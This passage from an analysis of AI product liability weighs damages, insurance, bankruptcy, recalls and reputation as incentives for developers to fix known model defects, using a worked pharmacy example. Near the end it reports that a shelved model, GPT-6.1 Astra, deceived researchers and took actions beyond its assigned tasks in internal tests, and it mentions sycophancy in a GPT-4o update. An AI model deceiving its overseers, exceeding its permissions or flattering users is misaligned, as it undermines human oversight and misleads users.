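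Some companies now sell new insurance for AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It assesses the tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, links insurance to an audit against its own standard. Both give the insured firm a reason to test. But assessing one firm's tool is different from pricing cover by how quickly the developer repairs the defects it learns about, and no insurer appears to have published such a price. To set one, an insurer would need a history of failure reports and repair dates, and Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may avoid collecting this kind of incident data.

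### When there isn't enough money

A company can't lose more than it has, so liability stops discouraging additional harm once the damages would bankrupt it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Ramakrishnan considers a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion. It can release a model in a way that creates a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1% chance of $5 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no legal reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, taking greater care might persuade a jury that the developer wasn't at fault, in which case it would survive.

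Ramakrishnan's second example shows the limits of that advantage. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The private cost below is the programme's price plus the chance of disaster times the $5 billion the developer could lose.

| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Private cost under strict liability | Cost to society |
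|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic programme. Under negligence, the advanced programme becomes its best choice if adopting it would fully protect the developer from a negligence verdict, because the programme's cost then falls to $50 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On these figures that incentive isn't strong enough, because even with complete protection from liability, a $200 million programme costs more than accepting a 1% chance of losing $5 billion. Neither rule would lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme,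 although it is by far the best for society.

Weil, who favours strict liability, would respond with punitive damages in smaller cases. If a model caused an injury that its developer could afford to compensate, and the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add an amount for the catastrophic risk. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had money. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which would be very hard.

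Most known defects create far too little liability to bankrupt a large developer. The pharmacy's model creates only about $30 million a year. Integrators are much more likely to run out of money. A software firm with $1 million in assets and no insurance loses only $1 million from a $5 million judgment, so it has less reason to add a safety check or pay extra for a repaired model.

Character Technologies, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Lawsuits were only part of its trouble, since its app was also expensive to run. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company listed more than 200 creditors and other parties to notify.

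The families of Character Technologies' users now face the problem that an insolvent integrator creates, although the company is an imperfect example of an integrator because it also trained its own models. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims usually share whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. If a bankrupt company sold all its assets for $30 million, the money would cover only six injuries like the pharmacy patient's, even if there were no other creditors.

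An integrator's bankruptcy can increase what the developer has to pay. An indemnity from a company with no money is worth little, and under joint and several liability the developer must also pay the integrator's share. A developer that sells to many small firms therefore has more reason to repair its model than one would expect from its contracts. It could also require each customer to carry insurance, as some suppliers of implant materials did, but the new AI exclusions in insurance policies will make that coverage harder for small firms to find.

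## Whether expected liability exceeds the cost of a fix

A developer that can afford to pay damages may still leave a defect in place because repairing it would cost more. If the developer cares only about money, it repairs a failure mode when:

cost of the fix < (harm the fix prevents × share of that harm that leads to payment × developer's share of the payment) + profit lost through damage to reputation and sales

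In the pharmacy example, the fix costs $20 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm. Suppose injured patients recover 10% of their losses, and the developer bears 40% of what they recover. Its liability is then $50 million × 0.1 × 0.4, or $2 million a year. The developer saves $18 million a year by leaving the defect unfixed, although fixing it would bring society a net gain of $30 million.

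Leaving reputation aside, liability justifies the $20 million fix only if the developer would otherwise pay at least 40% of the $50 million in patient losses. That percentage is the share of losses patients recover multiplied by the share of the recovery the developer pays. If patients recovered 60% of their losses and the developer paid all of it, the fix would be worthwhile. If the developer paid only 60% of the recovery, it would bear 36% of the losses and would still leave the defect unfixed. Contract caps and insolvent integrators can greatly raise or lower the developer's share.

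Legal fees add a little to the developer's incentive to fix the defect. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that victims and defendants together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar victims receive. If the developer spent 50 cents on its lawyers for each dollar of damages, not fixing the defect would cost it $3 million instead of $2 million.

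### Why so little harm leads to payment

The recovery rate can be 10% even if courts aren't hostile to claimants. Suppose half of the injured patients connect the injury with the refill message, half of those bring a claim, two-thirds of the claims lead to a payment, and the average payment covers 60% of the loss. Those four fractions multiply to 10%.

The first loss is probably the hardest to prevent. A patient who takes too much of a drug may think her illness has worsened, and her doctor may agree. Even if she suspects the message, she has to show that the overdose caused her injury, and she may need logs that the pharmacy or the developer holds. The pharmacy app's terms may also require private arbitration, where other patients with the same injury are unlikely to hear about her claim.

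Delay also reduces the cost of liability to the developer. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, estimate that someone who receives $10,000 five years after a $10,000 injury may be getting only about 75% of the value of the loss, unless the court adds interest. On the same basis, a $2 million liability that the developer pays in five years costs it about $1.5 million in today's money.

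They also describe an imaginary driver, Jones, whose defective brakes cause a crash. He loses $100,000, of which insurance covers $30,000. If he settles quickly for $60,000, his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer $10,000, which leaves him $40,000 short. The car maker's incentive to fix the brakes depends on the $60,000 it pays, so the lawyer's fee doesn't directly weaken it. But people who expect to keep so little may settle for less or never sue.

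### What would raise the developer's liability

The table shows how different changes might affect the pharmacy developer. The percentages are assumptions.

| Change | Losses patients recover | Developer's share | Developer's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | $2 million |
| Lawyers find more patients and pool their claims | 30% | 40% | $6 million |
| Courts make defect and causation easier to prove | 25% | 60% | $7.5 million |
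| Pooled claims and easier proof | 50% | 60% | $15 million |
| The same, plus punitive damages equal to half the compensation | 50% | 60% | $22.5 million |

Only the last combination makes the fix cheaper than paying claims. A moderate legal reform can therefore help injured patients a great deal without changing what the developer does.

Plaintiffs are unlikely to be able to pool their claims in a class action. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, American courts have overwhelmingly refused class actions in product liability cases since the late 1990s, except for some claims over medical monitoring. Lawyers can still share evidence and experts across separate suits, as in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, so one expert's analysis of the model could serve all the pharmacy patients.

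Punitive damages can't easily make up for a low recovery rate. Without the other changes, they would have to average nine times compensation to raise the developer's cost from $2 million to $20 million. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation. A developer can also settle most claims without paying punitive damages.

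### How wide integration changes the calculation

The more products a model is in, the more harm one fix prevents. If the pharmacy's model handled a billion long conversations a year instead of 500 million, the harm would double to $100 million, but retraining would still cost about $20 million. The two shares multiplied together would then have to reach only 0.2 for expected liability to match the cost of retraining. If the model handled just 150 million conversations, the harm would be $15 million, and the fix wouldn't be worth its cost even under full liability.

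Wide integration also spreads the claims across firms. With 100 integrators of equal size, the ten seriously injured patients will usually have claims involving about ten different firms, and many of those claims may settle without bringing in the developer. The developer can therefore end up paying a small share of the total even if a jury with all the facts would blame it for most of the harm.

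*Supply Chain Quality, Mandatory Insurance, and Recall Risk* (Echazu and Frascatore, 2012) examines a similar problem in ordinary supply chains, where a supplier skimps on quality while the manufacturer of the finished product bears the risk of a recall. The manufacturer can write harsh penalties into the supplier's contract, and insurance may have to be compulsory if the supplier couldn't otherwise be made to pay. A large model developer could usually pay, but the standard contracts cap its liability to integrators instead of imposing penalties.

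### Economic models of recalls

The formula treats the amount of liability as fixed, but a recall or warning can change how many people sue and how many stop using the product. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) analyses a manufacturer that learns how dangerous its product is only after selling it. Spier assumes that customers differ in how much they value using the product and that contacting them costs money.

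Suppose the values customers place on further use are spread evenly from $20 to $120, and the manufacturer discovers that continued use will cause $80 of harm per customer. The 60% of customers who value further use at less than $80 should stop. Under strict liability, the manufacturer compensates them for any injury, so they have no reason to stop unless it buys the product back.

If the manufacturer offers a price *p*, the share of customers who accept is (*p* − 20)/100, and it saves 80 − *p* on each of them. Its total saving is highest at a price of $50, which only 30% of customers accept. The saving then averages $9 across all customers, while society would gain an average of $18 if everyone who should stop using the product did. If contacting people costs $12 per customer, the manufacturer won't hold a recall, even though a recall could benefit society by more than it costs.

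Spier shows that a duty to warn can solve both problems. Under this duty, the manufacturer is liable only if it fails to give a warning whose benefits justify its cost. Once warned, customers bear their own losses, so everyone who values the product at less than the expected harm stops using it. A court would have to know how dangerous the product is, how much customers value it and what it would cost to reach them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions".

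The duty to warn works much less well for the pharmacy's AI model. In the economic model, the person warned is also the person who would be injured. Here the integrator gets the warning but the patient would be injured, so the integrator may reasonably decide, for its own purposes, to keep using the AI model. The economic model also leaves out repairs, and repairing an AI model can be better than persuading people to stop using it. But the result about low buyback prices probably carries over. A developer that wants integrators to leave a defective old version could pay for their testing of the new one, and it would tend to offer too little.

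*Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) considers whether customers who ignore a recall should keep their right to compensation. If they do, the manufacturer may recall too rarely or pay too little towards the cost of returning the product. If a recall ends the manufacturer's liability for future injuries, more customers return the product. For foundation models, this rule would make integrators switch to repaired versions sooner, since they alone would face claims over the old version. It would be unfair to apply the rule to an injured patient, who doesn't choose which version the integrator uses.

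A recall can also prompt lawsuits from people already injured. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) starts with Merck's withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of lawsuits followed. Ben-Shahar assumes that victims often can't tell whether the product caused their injury, and that courts treat a recall as a confession.

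Suppose a manufacturer has sold a product to 500,000 people and could sell it to another million, earning $50 from each, which is also what the product is worth to them. New evidence suggests that users suffer an average of $100 of harm, of which the product causes $60. Sales should stop, because $60 is more than $50. But the manufacturer compares two losses:

- If it keeps selling, it earns $50 million and pays $90 million for the harm its product causes to all 1.5 million users, so it loses $40 million.
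- If it recalls the product, the 500,000 past users all sue successfully for the full $100, and it loses $50 million.

A manufacturer that fears a recall will prompt past users to sue keeps selling the product. This incentive grows the longer the product has been on the market, because there are more past users. The manufacturer also has less reason to research the danger, since it may not act on what it finds. Courts could multiply the damages against manufacturers that don't recall, but they would need to know how much of the harm each product causes. Ben-Shahar therefore favours reducing liability for manufacturers that do recall.

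A developer that hosts its model can avoid much of this problem by fixing the defect quietly in a general update. Suppose it announces the defect instead, and the publicity leads last year's ten injured patients to recover 50% of their combined $50 million in losses rather than 10%. With a 40% share, the developer owes them another $8 million, four times what the fix saves it in a year of future liability, so it has a strong reason to stay quiet. However, most of these claims would be genuine, because logs can show which patients received a faulty message. Reducing the damages would encourage developers to announce defects, but it would leave injured patients with less compensation. It might be better to increase damages against a developer that knew of a defect and kept quiet.

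Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, examines the related problem of courts judging a design using information that nobody had when the manufacturer made it. In the 2005 paper, he lists this work among studies showing that such liability can keep safer products from reaching or staying on the market. That worry is reasonable for surprising failures but has little bearing on a known defect, because the developer has the information before the injury happens.

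### Whether product liability makes products safer at all

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability is worth having for many widely sold products. They argue that manufacturers of such products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because the media report dangers, customers leave and regulators step in. They therefore credit liability only with the extra safety it produces, and weigh that benefit against legal expenses and the higher prices that discourage people from buying useful products.

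They rely mainly on studies from the decades in which liability grew quickly:

| Product | Measure of liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' costs for claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly |
| Cars | Reported court cases about protection in crashes, 1950–1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
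| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine | Lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

John Graham, who did the car study, also examined five specific safety problems, including the Pinto's fuel tank. He concluded that reputation and regulation would eventually have produced all the improvements without liability, but he thought liability had sometimes made them happen sooner. For a known defect, that could be a large benefit. In the pharmacy example, a fix that arrives a year earlier prevents ten serious injuries.

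Goldberg and Zipursky object that none of these studies compares a world with liability to one without it. The studies measure the effect of moving to strict liability from negligence, under which injured people could already sue careless manufacturers. Two earlier reviews of the same research had reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because an aircraft maker must prevent crashes to have a product at all and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite interviews with executives of large firms, published in 1983, as evidence that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives were often unsure what the law required.

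In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) defended their skepticism about product liability. Later evidence is mixed. Helland and Tabarrok's aircraft study found fewer accidents after manufacturers' liability ended, while Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices suggested that lawsuits led to safer products. Neither study shows what a manufacturer would do about a known defect if nobody could ever sue.

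Someone injured by a defect the manufacturer knew about and could have fixed cheaply usually has a good negligence claim, even without strict liability. Studies of the switch to strict liability are therefore weak evidence about whether liability gets known defects fixed. They are better evidence that stricter liability adds little safety where customers and regulators are already watching.

Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning also gives some support to liability in the pharmacy example. They accept that market forces may fail when harm is infrequent or hard to trace, and harm from a missing dosage limit is both. They also think the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures people who aren't its customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because those people can't punish it by buying less. The patient is likewise a customer of the pharmacy, not of the developer. Regulation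 is also weaker for foundation models than for cars or drugs, and Ramakrishnan calls it "anemic".

### Reputation and other motives

Under the formula, a developer facing $2 million of liability will pay for the fix only if the defect would also cost it $18 million a year in lost profit. Long conversations earn the pharmacy's developer about $40 million a year, so it would have to lose 45% of that business. But a scandal can also affect sales of its other products. If the developer earns $2 billion a year in total, losing 0.9% of that is enough.

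Reputation can therefore be a much stronger motive than liability, but only if customers hear about the failure. It can also discourage a developer from disclosing the failure. Spier cites a 1985 study of car and drug recalls by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that companies' share values fell by much more than the direct cost of the recall. Other researchers have criticised that study, but if it is roughly right, manufacturers have a financial reason to avoid public recalls whatever the courts do.

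Developers sometimes hold back a model before it can hurt anyone. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

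OpenAI delayed the model although no user had been injured and no court had ordered anything, which is good evidence that a developer may delay a model without being forced by a lawsuit. OpenAI's reasons are much less clear. Its staff may have thought releasing the model would be wrong. The company may also have expected customers to reject an agent that acted without permission, or worried about future claims. Liability was probably not the main reason, because many of the losses such an agent causes would be purely financial, and product liability usually doesn't cover those.

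The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it still had new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. A developer faces a harder choice when thousands of integrators already use a defective model, because withdrawing it disrupts their products.

The failures in GPT-6.1 Astra were obvious to its testers, and millions of users could see the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Neither case offers much reassurance about a failure that occurs once per million conversations. If the developer's staff find such a failure, they may still choose to repair it because they don't want to hurt people, but they will have to argue for spending $20 million on a problem that customers haven't noticed.

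### Whether liability would suppress useful models

Liability strong enough to force repairs could also delay models that would make people safer. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2008 study by Nelson and Drews, who found that strict liability had increased accidents in small aircraft because it depressed sales of new planes and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that a new product may be safer overall but create an unfamiliar risk, and that a legal system biased against such risks will discourage innovation.

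The same thing could happen with the pharmacy's model. Suppose a new version omits dosage limits half as often, but the developer holds it back for six months because it fears lawsuits over the remaining failures. On average, the delay causes 2.5 additional serious injuries and $12.5 million of harm. A developer may also withdraw a useful model too readily if it can't charge for all the benefits users receive. Ben-Shahar recognises this as an exception to his argument about late recalls.

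These are good reasons to be careful about liability for failures that nobody knows how to prevent, but they are weaker for a known defect with an affordable fix, because the developer can avoid the liability by paying for the repair. The vaccine makers had no such option, which Goldberg and Zipursky say is partly why Congress replaced ordinary lawsuits with a federal compensation scheme. Implant suppliers couldn't avoid the lawsuits by making repairs either. The pharmacy's developer should also have a good defence if it releases the improved version at once and keeps working on the rest, because the old version was not a safer alternative.

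High legal expenses are a better argument against weak liability than against liability strong enough to prompt a fix. When patients recover 10% of their losses, they receive $5 million a year, the two sides spend more than that on legal expenses, and the developer still doesn't fix the model. If the developer expected to pay more than $20 million, it would fix the model, preventing new injuries and the lawsuits over them.
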